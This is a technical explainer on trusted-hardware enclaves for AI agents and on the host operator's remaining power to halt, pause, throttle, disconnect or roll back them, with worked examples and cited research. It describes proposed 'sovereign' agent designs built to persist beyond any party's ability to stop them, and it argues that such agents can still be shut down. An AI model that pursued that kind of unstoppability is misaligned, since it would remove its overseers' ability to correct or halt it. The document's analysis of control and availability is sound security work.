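# What a host machine's operator can still do to an AI agent running in an enclave

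## Enclave-hosted agents and the people who run their machines

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to work through a task in many steps, calling outside tools and keeping a memory, with little or no human help between steps. Many agents run on machines that belong to someone else, typically a cloud company. The owner of an ordinary machine can read everything in its memory and alter any program on it, and so can copy an agent's passwords, rewrite its instructions or post in its name. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are processor features that prevent the owner, and even the machine's operating system, from reading or altering a program's memory. An enclave is a program, or a whole virtual machine, running under that protection.

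Developers have run AI agents in enclaves since at least 2024, including agents that hold money and social-media accounts. The host operator is whoever controls the physical machine and the software that starts, schedules and connects the enclave. The operator cannot read or rewrite an agent inside the enclave, but can still switch it off.

### The case of tee_hee_he

The AI agent tee_hee_he launched on 29 October 2024, according to *truth of AI Agent*, a page from Phala, the company behind the software framework the agent ran on. The agent posted on Twitter (now X) every 30 minutes and held a wallet on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Its makers, from Nous Research and Teleport/Flashbots, wanted to show that no human was writing the posts.

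According to Nous Research's published account, code inside the enclave generated a new password for the Twitter account and a private key for the wallet (the secret number that authorises payments), and kept both inside. The makers concluded that they could not tamper with the agent or interfere with its accounts. In the same passage, they noted that the agent ran on a single machine and that they could "pull the power plug".

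The makers of tee_hee_he set the enclave to print the account's credentials to a log seven days after launch, so that a person could recover the account. If the hardware worked as designed, the makers could not post as tee_hee_he during that week, but they could have stopped it from posting at any time.

### What an enclave protects and what attestation proves

An operating system can normally look into every program it runs. On a rented machine, it usually runs under a hypervisor, which divides one physical computer into several virtual ones. A TEE prevents both from accessing the enclave's memory. The processor encrypts that memory and blocks access from outside, and *AI Identity* (2026) lists the hardware's owner among those kept out.

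Products differ in how much they enclose. Intel's SGX protects selected parts of one application. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. tee_hee_he ran in one on TDX. Nvidia's H100 extends the protection to the memory of the graphics processor, where large models run, but it relies on a protected Intel or AMD processor beside it.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) lists four security properties of a TEE: a check of the code before it starts, isolation of its memory while it runs, protected channels for input, and encrypted storage for the data it saves. The list does not include a guarantee that the code will keep running. The encrypted storage is usually called sealing, and its key depends on the enclave's code and, in most designs, on one particular processor.

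Remote attestation lets a distant party who cannot see the machine check which code an enclave started with. The hardware signs a statement, called a quote, that identifies the code. For tee_hee_he, the quote contained a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the input changes) of the whole virtual-machine image and its starting parameters. It also recorded the hardware's configuration, including whether its firmware was a version known to be secure, and carried a chain of signatures leading back to Intel's public key. The application could fill one more field, and the makers' code wrote the Twitter account's name there immediately after resetting the password. Anyone could download the published source, build the image and compare the hashes. If they matched, the quote could only have been created after that code had taken over that account.

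So the outsider no longer has to take the makers' word, and relies instead on Intel and on a reading of the published code. But *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of enclaves for AI agents, stresses that attestation identifies code without showing that its aims are good. An enclave will run a badly specified agent just as faithfully as a good one. Attestation also doesn't cover what happens outside the enclave. The language model behind tee_hee_he ran elsewhere, and the makers said openly that they were trusting OpenRouter, the service that passed on their queries, to run it honestly.

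A quote also shows only that the enclave was running when the quote was made, and its signature remains valid even after someone unplugs the machine. To check whether the enclave is still running, an outsider can request a new quote containing a number they have just chosen. A correct reply shows that the enclave was running when it answered. If no reply comes, the outsider learns very little about why.

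### Why put an agent in an enclave

The most obvious reason to run an agent in an enclave is distrust of the host. An agent gathers private material over weeks of use and holds passwords for other services. Forough and colleagues point out that a cloud provider with access to the hypervisor can read all of it unencrypted, whatever protections the application adds. Encrypting data on disk and over the network does not prevent this, because the program has to decrypt the data to work on it.

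Some deployers (whoever wrote or launched the agent) put only the agent's key in an enclave. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes Turnkey, a signing service that keeps wallet keys in an enclave and signs a request only if it meets set rules. The agent itself can run on an ordinary machine, and someone who breaks into that machine cannot easily get the key.

The makers of tee_hee_he used an enclave for a less familiar reason, to protect the agent from themselves. They cite Truth Terminal, a well-known account whose human operator copied over the AI's posts by hand. Its followers could not check that he never wrote or withheld a post. Promising to forget the password would not have solved this, since nobody can verify that a person has forgotten something. An enclave lets a deployer give up access in a way that others can check. This matters more once money is involved, because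 a stranger can pay the agent without having to trust the person who launched it.

Some writers conclude that nobody can stop such an agent. Hu and Rong (2026) argue in *Sovereign Agents* that decentralised infrastructure gives the agents running on it a capacity to persist and act that others cannot override. Hu and Fangting (2026) go further in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, describing agents that generate and seal their own keys, so that not even the deployer can extract them, and that earn the money to pay for their computing. In this design, the chip makers, computing networks and others these agents depend on can neither see inside them nor stop them. The paper is speculative design built around a fictional technical standard dated 2035, but Hu and Fangting insist that the starting point already exists. They cite Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 whose agents hold wallets, issue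 tokens to fund themselves and produce successor agents.

The claim about keys holds to the extent that the hardware is secure. The claim about stopping conflates blockchains with enclaves. A public blockchain keeps the same records on thousands of independent computers, so a contract stored there survives the loss of any one of them, but an enclave runs on a single machine. Unless somebody has arranged a replacement elsewhere, that machine's operator can cut the power and stop the only process able to spend the agent's money, which stays safely on the blockchain. Hu and Fangting themselves describe agents that freeze when they can no longer pay for their next transaction, so an agent's survival already depends on what others will supply.

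### How agents use enclaves now

In practice, protection is less complete than these arguments suggest. Forough and colleagues found that most workable designs protect the most valuable part of an agent and leave the rest outside the enclave. They consider SGX suitable for small sensitive pieces such as credentials, and confidential virtual machines suitable for whole agent services. Three of the seven systems they examined in depth protect only a model answering queries, without tools or lasting memory. They also report that no deployed framework yet protects the large searchable stores that hold agents' long-term memory.

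Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. The survey cites benchmarks in which protected graphics processors lost 4 to 8 percent of their throughput. It also cites a 2025 poll by the market-research firm IDC, in which 18 percent of more than 600 technology executives said their organisations had confidential computing in production and another 57 percent said theirs were testing it. The poll covered every kind of workload, so it shows that ordinary companies can get the hardware but gives little indication of how many agents run on it.

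*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, one of the more complete designs, built on AMD and Nvidia hardware. Omega runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine, because when each agent had its own, each virtual machine took about 18 seconds to start and one server could hold only around 500. The agents are isolated from one another, and the language model runs inside the same protection. An operator who shuts down that virtual machine therefore stops every agent in it.

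### Four parties

Four parties matter when someone asks who can do what to an enclave-hosted agent.

Everyone else has to trust the chip maker, which designs the processor and vouches for the signatures on its attestation quotes. The host operator runs the machine, and the deployer wrote or launched the agent. The outsiders are all the people who deal with the agent from a distance: its users, the people who trade with it and the followers of its account. Bodea and colleagues also treat the suppliers of models and tools as separate parties. In terms of who can stop the agent, these suppliers are mostly outsiders that the agent needs to reach.

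One person can fill several of these roles. The makers of tee_hee_he deployed the agent and could also unplug its machine. Their proof still held because the signature on the quote traced back to Intel. When a deployer rents a server instead, a stranger can unplug it. An outsider may also be the host. For example, someone who trades against an agent could own the machine it runs on and would profit if the agent answered late.

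The firm that makes the chip should not also operate the host machine. An outsider relies on the chip maker's signature because the host's operator might lie. If one firm does both jobs, the evidence about the machine comes from the operator whose honesty is in doubt.

In Hu and Fangting's scenario, the person who deployed the agent dies or loses the keys, and the agent keeps trading with nobody accountable for it. They conclude that nobody can then shut it down. But if the agent runs in an enclave on one machine, the host operator still can, and may be the only person left who can.

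### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers usually sort what can go wrong with a system into failures of confidentiality, integrity and availability. For an agent that has to pay a supplier from its wallet every Friday, examples would be a leaked wallet key, an altered payment and a missed payment, respectively.

Confidentiality means only those entitled to a piece of information can learn it, so the host operator cannot read the wallet's private key. Integrity means nobody can alter code or data without authority, so the host operator cannot change the supplier's address to his own. Availability means the system runs and can be reached when it is needed, which here means the agent is running on Friday, signs the payment and gets it to the blockchain.

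Enclaves are meant to protect confidentiality and integrity, not availability, and even that protection is incomplete. Forough and colleagues treat leaks through timing and memory access patterns as an unsolved problem. Their survey does not include availability among its nine security goals for agents in enclaves, and Bodea and colleagues likewise exclude denial of service from the attacks Omega defends against.

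### The forms of stopping power

Stopping power is the host operator's ability to halt, pause, slow or disconnect an enclave without breaking into it. According to Forough and colleagues, an operator can refuse to schedule a confidential virtual machine, starve it of processor time, terminate it, or return it to an earlier state. An operator who controls the network connection can also cut it off. The table groups these actions into four forms and gives one consequence of each for the agent that pays on Fridays.

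| Form | What the host operator does | A consequence for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Ends the enclave or cuts the power | The money stays in the wallet and the agent cannot spend it |
| Pause or slow | Withholds processor time | The payment goes out after the deadline |
| Disconnect | Cuts or filters the network link | The agent signs the payment, which never reaches the blockchain |
| Restart | Starts the enclave again, perhaps from an old copy of its saved state | The agent pays the same invoice twice, having lost its record of the first payment |

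None of these four actions requires the private key or a flaw in the chip, but some are easier to detect than others. A halted agent is easy to notice, at least for anyone expecting to hear from it. A slowed agent looks much like one on a busy server, so an outsider would struggle to tell whether the operator was slowing it maliciously.

Halting an agent does the most lasting damage when the key to its money existed only in the enclave's memory and the deployer arranged no backup, because no one can then access the money. Disconnecting an agent does the most harm when its language model runs elsewhere, as tee_hee_he's did, because without the network the agent can neither post nor query its model.

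Restarting is the least obvious of the four, because the agent comes back and seems to work normally. If the operator supplies an old but genuine copy of the agent's saved state, the restart is a rollback. Forough and colleagues warn that a rolled-back agent can still pass attestation, because its code is unchanged and only its memory is out of date.

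## Why trusted hardware lets the host stop, pause or slow an agent

A confidential virtual machine depends on the host's hypervisor to start it, schedule it and allocate its memory. The hardware checks the hypervisor's actions as they happen and can block one, such as an attempt to read the agent's memory, but it cannot force the hypervisor to act. An operator can therefore stop an agent by having the hypervisor not schedule its virtual machine.

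### The life of a confidential virtual machine

*Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (Weerasena, Das and Mishra, 2026) sets out the steps for AMD's SEV, where a small security coprocessor inside the chip does much of the checking. On Intel's TDX, the TDX Module does this checking. The module is Intel firmware that sits between the hypervisor and the protected virtual machine, which engineers call the guest.

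At launch, the host chooses the physical machine, decides how much memory the guest gets, and loads its firmware, operating system and start-up settings. Reshetova and Bilbao advise in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, a page of the Linux kernel's documentation, that everything the host loads should be treated as untrusted until attestation has confirmed it. The coprocessor creates an encryption key for the guest, encrypts its initial memory and computes the fingerprint that goes into the attestation. The deployer sends in secrets such as a wallet key only after checking the attestation, so an agent launched from altered code receives none. The operator can also refuse to launch the agent, because the hardware does not require the host to load anything.

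To run a launched guest, the hypervisor assigns it one of the chip's encryption slots and issues an instruction that enters the guest. The guest then runs until something returns control to the hypervisor, usually a timer that the hypervisor set beforehand. When the guest exits, the processor encrypts its registers (the small stores holding the values it is working on), and when the guest is re-entered, the processor detects any change to them, so the hypervisor can't edit a calculation halfway through. But the hypervisor alone decides when to issue the entry instruction again, and the processor never requires it to do so.

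The hypervisor also chooses which pages of physical memory the guest gets. SEV-SNP keeps a table of who owns each page, and the guest has to accept a page before using it. If the host swaps one page for another, the hardware blocks the access. This protects the agent's data, but the agent cannot continue without the missing page, so attempted tampering stops it. An operator can also slow the agent without tampering. Habeeb and Chen (2026) point out in *Ringmaster* that an operating system that manages an enclave's memory can delay its response to page faults, which occur when a program needs memory that the system has yet to supply.

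Interrupts are signals that prompt a processor to handle a new event, such as an arriving network packet or an expired timer. The host passes most of them on to the guest. Confidential virtual machines restrict which interrupts the host can inject, because a false or badly timed one might make the guest's operating system behave harmfully, but they don't prevent the host from withholding interrupts. An agent that has set itself to wake on Friday usually depends on the host to deliver the timer interrupt, and won't wake without it.

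The hypervisor can end the guest at any time, without the guest's permission. The coprocessor then deletes the guest's encryption key, so nobody can decrypt what is left in memory. This keeps the agent's secrets from the next customer on the machine, but it also means that even the operator can't undo the shutdown unless the agent saved its state elsewhere first.

### Denial of service in the published threat models

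Chip makers and standards bodies are open about this. A threat model lists the attacks that a product's designers set out to withstand. Threat models for confidential computing leave out denial of service by the host, which means making the guest unusable without breaking into it. Reshetova and Bilbao write that the host keeps full control over the guest's resources, such as processor time, memory and network bandwidth, and can deny them at any time. They give this control as the reason such attacks are outside the scope of the Linux threat model.

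The Confidential Computing Consortium is the industry body that promotes the technology. Its 2022 paper, *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing*, defines a TEE by the confidentiality of its data and the integrity of its data and code. The definition omits availability, and the paper states that current hardware TEEs do not address attacks on it. It suggests that software projects and service providers may offer some protection, but this is little help to a hosted agent, because the service provider is the party that can shut it down.

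*Confidential Computing*, a survey by Bertani, Caraccio and colleagues from the Politecnico di Milano and the memory maker Micron, compares the threat models of four commercial technologies: Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV, Arm's CCA and IBM's PEF. All four treat denial of service against the guest as out of scope. TDX, SEV and PEF do protect the hypervisor against a guest that tries to disable it, while CCA's protection depends on the implementation.

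Makers design trusted hardware so that a guest can't stop the host from taking back the machine, and they don't guarantee the guest any time on it. They do this because a cloud server runs many customers' virtual machines at once, and a guest that could refuse to give up the processor would take it away from everyone else, including the owner.

These exclusions mean nobody should expect a patch that prevents a hypervisor from stopping a guest. Stopping a guest is documented behavior, whereas the ability to read a guest's memory would be a flaw for the chip maker to fix.

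Some users deal with this problem by assuming that the host will cooperate. Yuhala, Göttel and colleagues (2025), in *On Real-Time Guarantees in Intel SGX and TDX*, studied whether software with strict deadlines, such as controls for an electricity grid, could run in Intel enclaves. They concluded that strict guarantees are theoretically infeasible, because the host can deny service or give the enclave false timing information. They therefore assumed a cloud provider that might want to read its customers' data but is bound by contract to keep their machines running. That assumption is fair for a utility renting servers from a large cloud company, but much weaker for an agent that trades, because an operator on the other side of the trade could gain far more from a well-timed stoppage than breaching the contract would cost.

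### The two liveness conditions

Confidentiality requires that nobody read the protected data, and integrity that nobody change it. A machine that is powered off meets both requirements. Availability is different because it requires something to happen, which computer scientists call a liveness requirement. Weerasena and colleagues wrote down two versions of this requirement for confidential virtual machines.

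The notation represents a running computer as a sequence of states m₀, m₁, m₂, …. The value of curr(mᵢ) is v if the guest virtual machine has the processor and h if the hypervisor has it. S(mᵢ) is the guest's state, and Ready(S(mᵢ)) means that the guest is ready to run. Both conditions must hold for every i.

Host-side liveness:

curr(mᵢ) = v ⇒ ∃ j ≥ i : curr(mⱼ) = h

In words, whenever the guest has the processor, the hypervisor gets it back at some later point.

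Guest-side liveness:

curr(mᵢ) = h ∧ Ready(S(mᵢ)) ⇒ ∃ j > i : curr(mⱼ) = v ∧ S(mⱼ) ≠ S(mᵢ)

In words, whenever the hypervisor has the processor and the guest is ready to run, the guest later runs and reaches a new state. In one place the paper uses S for the guest's full execution state, and in another for its lifecycle stage, such as running or deactivated. Only the full execution state makes sense here, since a guest can compute for days without leaving the running stage.

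The researchers, one of whom works at AMD, built a model of SEV from public specifications and used an automated solver to look for any sequence of states that would break a property. The attacker in the model can pause, end and start virtual machines. All 14 confidentiality and all 7 integrity properties passed. The paper defines and reports two availability properties, which are the conditions above, though one passage mentions three. Guest-side liveness failed. Host-side liveness passed because the hypervisor can always regain control through a physical timer or end the guest.

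When the guest is ready to run and the hypervisor has the processor, no check in SEV stops the hypervisor from keeping it indefinitely, which would prevent the guest from making any further progress. Weerasena and colleagues argue that the same holds for any confidential virtual machine under an untrusted hypervisor. They ran their check only on the model of SEV, but their argument relies only on the hypervisor controlling scheduling, which it also does under TDX.

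A scheduler could satisfy both conditions by giving the hypervisor and the guest alternate turns. The guest-side condition fails because the scheduler belongs to the host, which the guest is supposed to be protected from. One remedy is to put the scheduler where the host's software can't tamper with it.

### Small devices with a trusted scheduler

Researchers have built enclaves of this kind for small devices rather than servers. Alder, Van Bulck and colleagues (2021) designed Aion, which runs on a modified version of Sancus, an experimental processor for embedded devices. Aion puts the scheduler in its own enclave, so an attacker who controls everything else on the device cannot rewrite it.

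A protected scheduler is useless if another program can keep the processor indefinitely. According to the project's description on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, Aion changes the processor to limit how long a program can run without interruption. Control then returns to the scheduler, which can give each protected program its turn. Alder and colleagues report that protected programs kept making progress, with predictable delays, even when an attacker could run any code on the device. The guarantee covers only a limited number of programs, because all their deadlines must fit into one processor's time. Alder's doctoral dissertation, *Interface Sanitization and Real-Time Scheduling for Enclaved Execution* (2023), describes the work as a first step.

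*RT-TEE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) does something similar with Arm's TrustZone, a more widely used technology that divides a processor into a normal side for an ordinary operating system and a secure side for protected programs. A small trusted scheduler splits time between the two sides, and a second one manages the programs on the secure side. The ordinary operating system's more complicated scheduler stays on the normal side, where an attacker who breaks into it cannot take time away from protected programs. Chenyang Lu, one of the designers, explains in WashU's *Zhang lab takes on cyber-physical system hackers* (2022) that real-time systems have traditionally relied on the operating system's scheduler, which an attacker may control.

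RT-TEE requires hardware that can isolate resources across the whole system, a secure timer that takes control back from untrusted software, and a clock that nobody can alter. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Demo*, used recorded flight data to simulate a drone navigating a machine hall. Without this protection, an attacker who halved the processor's frequency left the drone's control software with too little computing time. At one stretch the drone's path was off by more than 3 metres, enough to crash into the machinery. With RT-TEE running, the system blocked the frequency change during critical tasks, and the error stayed small.

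Most earlier designs that guaranteed processor time gave programs hardly any of the services of a normal operating system. Ringmaster, which Habeeb and Chen tested on a Raspberry Pi and a drone, lets an enclave put requests to Linux in a shared queue and keep running without waiting for the answer. If Linux does not send network traffic, the flight controller still stabilises the drone. The design cannot force Linux to provide a service, but it ensures that the enclave can keep running without it.

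Wang, Wang and Zhang, in *Secure and Timely GPU Execution in Cyber-physical Systems*, extend timing guarantees to graphics processors, which earlier designs had left out. Their design is still meant for machines such as self-driving cars. Habeeb and Chen note that Intel's SGX does not meet their hardware requirements because it leaves interrupts and devices to the operating system's kernel. They also struggled to find real products that use enclaves to guarantee availability. Even on small devices, enclaves mostly handle secure start-up and cryptography.

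### Who controls the power supply

A bigger obstacle to using these designs for hosted agents is that they assume a different attacker. A drone's owner wants it to stay in the air, and the attacker is someone who has broken into its software remotely. Habeeb and Chen assume this attacker never has physical access to the chip. They also require the system to manage power, voltage and clock speed independently of the untrusted operating system. *End-to-End Security for Distributed Event-Driven Enclave Applications on Heterogeneous TEEs* (Scopelliti, Pouyanrad and colleagues, 2022) connects enclaves on SGX, TrustZone and Sancus into one application. It also assumes the attacker has no physical access. Even then, it offers no general guarantee of availability, since an attacker can suppress the network traffic between the parts.

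The operator of a hosted agent can enter the server room and cut the power. The scheduler, the program that chooses which instructions run next, then stops running. In the notation of Weerasena and colleagues, the sequence of states ends, so there is no later state mⱼ in which the guest could make progress. A built-in battery would delay this until it ran down or the operator opened the case and disconnected it.

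A trusted scheduler on a server would still be useful. If it also controlled the processor's clock speed and the guest's memory, the operator could no longer pause the agent for ten minutes or quietly halve its speed. He would have to cut the power or the network, which the people dealing with the agent are more likely to notice. The cloud company would lose flexibility, because it could not take back processor time it had already promised to a guest, even if another customer needed it more.

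### Pausing and throttling

The hypervisor pauses a guest when it stops running it. The encrypted memory stays in place, and the guest resumes from the instruction where it stopped when the hypervisor runs it again. Operators pause guests for ordinary reasons such as maintenance, and the usual virtual machine management software includes a command for it.

The host can throttle an agent by pausing it repeatedly for short periods. If the hypervisor lets a guest run for 5 milliseconds out of every 100, the guest gets a 5% share of the processor. An agent that needs 40 seconds of processor time to decide on a trade would then take 40 ÷ 0.05 = 800 seconds, or 13 minutes and 20 seconds. At a 1% share, it would take 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes. Given the same inputs, the agent reaches the same decision each time, but the price it used may have changed by then.

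Guest-side liveness holds throughout this example because the guest keeps making progress, and the condition requires only that progress come eventually. An agent with deadlines would need a stronger guarantee that limits how long it waits for each turn to run. Aion and RT-TEE provide this guarantee to programs on small devices.

How much a reduced share of the processor slows an agent depends on how much of its computation runs on the host. The 40 seconds here are all computation on the host's processor. An agent like tee_hee_he, whose language model ran elsewhere, spends much of its time waiting for replies, and throttling the host's processor does not slow the remote model. Throttling can slow an agent much more if its model runs inside the enclave. The operator can also slow an agent without reducing its share, by lowering the clock speed, as in the drone simulation, or by delaying the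 agent's memory requests.

### What an agent can know about elapsed time

When a paused agent resumes, its memory and registers are unchanged, so it cannot tell from them that time has passed. To detect the pause, it needs a clock that the host cannot falsify.

The host's own clock fails this test. Reshetova and Bilbao list a false time among the harmful inputs that a host can feed to a guest. SGX enclaves are in a particularly weak position because they have no direct access to a clock, a network or storage and have to ask untrusted software for all three, as *Aurora* (2018) explains. In 2025, Yuhala and colleagues found that SGX enclaves still relied on the operating system for the time.

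Some enclave programs try to keep time by counting the passes of a loop, assuming that each pass takes about the same time. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Aion Attacks* (unrelated to the Aion scheduler), defeated such timers in two ways, using only software. They triggered the processor's overheating protection, which slowed the processor below the minimum speed that the timer's design assumed. They also kept pushing data out of the processor's fast cache, so that the timer's instructions took longer. A slowed timer counts too few passes and so reports less time than has passed.

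Confidential virtual machines have a better option, the timestamp counter in Intel and AMD processors, which ticks at a constant rate. TDX gives each guest a view of this counter that the host cannot adjust while the guest exists, and AMD offers the same on SEV-SNP as an optional feature, Secure TSC. The counter keeps ticking while the guest is paused. At a billion ticks per second, a 70-minute pause adds 4.2 trillion ticks between readings, so the agent can tell that it has lost 70 minutes. It can't tell why, and the counter doesn't give the date.

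To learn the date, the agent can ask an outside server to sign the current time together with a number the agent has just chosen, so that the host cannot pass off an old reply as new. The host can still delay a genuine reply, so on its own a message signed at 14:00 proves only that it is now 14:00 or later. If the agent's protected counter shows 3 minutes passed between the request and the reply, the agent knows the time is between 14:00 and 14:03. Longer delays make the answer less precise, and if the host blocks the reply, the agent has only its counter.

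Suppose an agent has borrowed money on a blockchain and pledged tokens as collateral. The price of the tokens falls at 12:00, and the lending contract will sell them unless the agent tops up the collateral within 60 minutes. The operator pauses the agent at 12:00 and resumes it at 13:10. The agent's keys are safe, its code is unaltered and it can still pass attestation. It has the money for the top-up and can sign a valid payment, but the contract sold the tokens at 13:00.

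An agent without a trustworthy clock would now act as if it were still 12:00 and send the money. With a protected counter, it could see that the deadline had passed and keep the money. But the operator can still pause the agent between checking the time and sending the payment, so an agent that checks at 12:50 and finds ten minutes left may not send anything until 13:10.

It's safer to have the recipient enforce the deadline. If the agent writes an expiry time of 13:00 into the payment, and the lending contract rejects payments that arrive after their expiry, a late top-up does no further harm. This protects only the top-up money, since the tokens are still sold. The agent can also top up long before any deadline, so that a pause has to last days rather than an hour to do damage, but this ties up money it could have used elsewhere.

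## Blocking and delaying an agent's messages

An enclave can reach the outside world only through the host's operating system, as *Designing a Provenance Analysis for SGX Enclaves* (2022) notes, so even an agent that runs without interruption depends on the host for every message. Encryption stops the host from reading a message or altering it unnoticed, but doesn't force the host to deliver it. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) notes that even when a client and an enclave communicate over a secure channel, the server between them can discard what either sends.

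### The path of one message

*Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025) describes Phala's framework for running ordinary software in confidential virtual machines. Outsiders can reach an agent on dstack through a gateway, a program that accepts connections from the internet and forwards each one to the right virtual machine. The gateway runs in its own enclave. According to Phala's *Architecture*, the gateway and the agent's virtual machine check each other's attestation before any traffic flows.

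Suppose an agent is running an auction, and it replies "bid received" to a bidder who has connected through the gateway. The reply travels as follows:

1. Inside the agent's virtual machine, WireGuard, a program that creates an encrypted tunnel between two machines, encrypts the reply with a key that the host doesn't have.
2. The virtual machine hands the encrypted packets to the host's software, which passes them to the physical network card and on to the gateway.
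3. The gateway decrypts the reply inside its own enclave and encrypts it again with TLS, the standard protection for web traffic.
4. The gateway's host sends the result across the internet to the bidder.

| Who handles the packets | What they can see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of the agent's machine | The gateway's address, and the size and timing of each packet | Drop, delay or reorder packets, or cut the link to the gateway |
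| Operator of the gateway's machine | The addresses of the bidder and the agent's machine, and the size and timing of each packet | The same, for one chosen bidder or one chosen agent |
| Internet carriers beyond the gateway | The addresses of the gateway and the bidder, and the size and timing of each packet | The same, for traffic on their own lines |

The gateway program briefly handles the reply unencrypted. Phala's *TLS passthrough* describes an alternative in which the gateway forwards traffic without decrypting it, so only the agent and the bidder can read it. The gateway's operator can still drop the packets.

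The tunnel hides the bidder's address from the operator of the agent's machine, unless he also runs the gateway's machine and can compare the traffic leaving each. Phala puts the delay from routing and from the tunnel at under a millisecond each, so if a packet leaves the agent's machine and one of similar size leaves the gateway a millisecond or two later, they probably carry the same message. One operator may well run both machines. In its 2025 audit of dstack, the security firm zkSecurity reported that software on the host supplies the gateway's address and that the deployer cannot set it. In the default build settings, that address points back to the host machine. A host that supplied a false address would stop the agent from reaching the real gateway, but it still could not read the traffic, because an impostor gateway would fail attestation.

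When an agent opens a connection without such a tunnel, for example to a price service, its host sees the other party's address. Reshetova and Bilbao warn that the host fully controls data passing between a guest and its devices, so the agent has to encrypt everything before passing it to the host.

To block a message, the host has to keep dropping packets until the sender gives up, because the sender's software resends any packet that isn't acknowledged. The host can choose which of two connections to serve first, but it can't rearrange the contents of one encrypted connection without breaking that connection.

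### Four uses of control over the network

The crudest way to block an agent's messages is to disconnect it completely. The agent keeps running but cannot send or receive anything, and everyone who deals with it loses contact at once.

Blocking one counterpart is harder to notice, because the host drops packets to and from a single address and the agent still answers everyone else.

The host can also delay incoming information. Suppose an agent sells tokens at the latest price it has received, $100. The market price rises to $108, and the host holds back the update for ten seconds while its operator buys 50 tokens from the agent. He can resell them for a profit of 50 × $8 = $400. The agent can't detect the delay by checking the update's signature, which is still valid. If the agent has a clock the host cannot falsify, it can refuse to trade on prices more than two seconds old. The operator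 can then still stop the sale, but he can't profit from a ten-second delay. Phala warns that services reporting a blockchain's current state can also be out of date, and recommends that dstack's key management service consult several of them. This helps when one service is out of date, but the host can delay the responses from all of them.

A host can also suppress an agent's outgoing results. In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) built a trading agent that attaches a proof to each decision, showing that the declared model and tools produced it. They assume that the host may suppress, delay or reorder these outputs, and their guarantees cover only results that eventually arrive. If an agent makes ten forecasts and the host releases only the six that turned out well, all six proofs are valid and the agent's record looks perfect. They also acknowledge that a host could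 present an old output as current, and suggest preventing this with cryptographic timestamps. A timestamp would expose a forecast released late, but not one that the host never released.

### An auction with one bidder missing

An agent in an enclave is selling a digital artwork. It accepts encrypted bids until noon, and the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid. Ana bids $70 and Ben bids $100. The host operator wants the artwork too, and bids $75 under another name.

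The operator can't read the other bids, but the bidders connect directly to his machine, so he can see their addresses. He knows that Ben usually bids high, so he drops Ben's packets. At noon the agent has bids of $70 and $75, correctly chooses the higher one and signs the result. Its code is unaltered and it passes attestation, yet the seller receives $25 less than Ben would have paid.

If the operator had blocked Ana as well, he could have won with a bid of $1. *Censorship-Resistant Sealed-Bid Auctions on Blockchains* (Alpos, Heimbach and colleagues, 2026) describes this attack on blockchain auctions, where someone who can censor every rival wins almost for free. Blocking more bidders lowers the price but also leads to more complaints.

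The operator can defeat Ben's bid without blocking it permanently, by delivering it one second after the noon deadline. Alpos and colleagues point out that a blockchain's usual guarantee against censorship, that a transaction will eventually be included, is useless to a bidder with a deadline.

A host can also learn secrets by changing the order in which messages reach the enclave. In the auction example in *Blockchain and Trusted Computing* (2018), if the host delivers the instruction to close when the enclave has received only one bid, the result reveals that bid, which should have stayed secret.

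### Who is to blame for silence

Ben sends his bid at 11:50, tries again at 11:55 and hears nothing. The host may have blocked his messages, a router may have failed, the agent may have crashed, or the agent may have received his bid and ignored it. In each case, Ben sees only an unanswered message. Requesting a fresh attestation quote doesn't help, because the request and the reply would take the same path through the host.

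Ben can rule out some explanations. If Ana is still getting replies, the agent hasn't crashed. If he also fails to get through on his phone's mobile connection, his home internet is probably not at fault. If the agent's published code acknowledges every bid, the agent probably didn't ignore him, although this is harder to establish when a language model decides whom to answer. That leaves the host, the gateway (if there is one) and the networks in between as possible causes.

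Proving to anyone else that the host blocked a message is even harder. In *Vigil*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) study groups of computers that vote on the contents of a blockchain, where a dishonest member can send its votes to some members and withhold them from others. Two contradictory signed votes are enough to prove dishonesty, but withholding a vote leaves no signed evidence. A third party also cannot tell whether the sender never sent a message or the recipient received it and is denying it. In the auction, Ben might never have sent a bid and might be claiming that the host blocked him in order to get the sale cancelled.

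Cheng and colleagues prove that if up to f members may be dishonest, no rule can safely convict a member on fewer than f + 1 such complaints. Suppose one dishonest member stays silent toward a group S of honest ones. If |S| ≤ f, everyone else would see exactly the same thing if the silent member were honest and all of S were lying. For example, if up to three bidders might lie, three complaints against the host could all be false, so it takes four to guarantee that at least one is honest.

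Even an honest complaint may result from ordinary network loss. At a 2% loss rate, a rule that convicted on f + 1 accusations falsely accused 91.2% of honest members. Requiring accusations from more than half of all members reduced this to 0.002%. In the protocol Cheng and colleagues propose, members publish signed lists of the votes they received and then check one another's claims. In their example with 31 members, one member can still ignore up to ten honest others without being convicted, so an auction host that blocks only Ben is far below the threshold.

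Lewis-Pye, Roughgarden and colleagues (2025), in *Accountable Liveness*, had earlier examined the case where a group stops confirming transactions. They showed that the honest members can prove who was responsible only if fewer than half the members are dishonest and the network is unreliable less than half the time. Their theorem concerns voting protocols, but Ben's dispute with the host has the same difficulty, because there are two parties, either of whom may be lying, and no honest majority to settle the matter.

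Both papers assign blame to a whole computer. An enclave shares its host's network connection, so outsiders can't tell the two apart, and a host that blocks messages can damage an honest agent's reputation. Under a rule that confiscates the deposit of any host whose agent's messages stop arriving, an honest operator will also sometimes lose the deposit because someone else's cable broke.

### Numbered messages and heartbeats

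If an agent numbers and signs its messages, a recipient who gets message 7 and then message 9 knows that number 8 is missing, and the host can't forge a replacement. But the recipient can detect the gap only once a later message arrives. If the host drops everything after number 7, the recipient can't tell whether the agent sent number 8.

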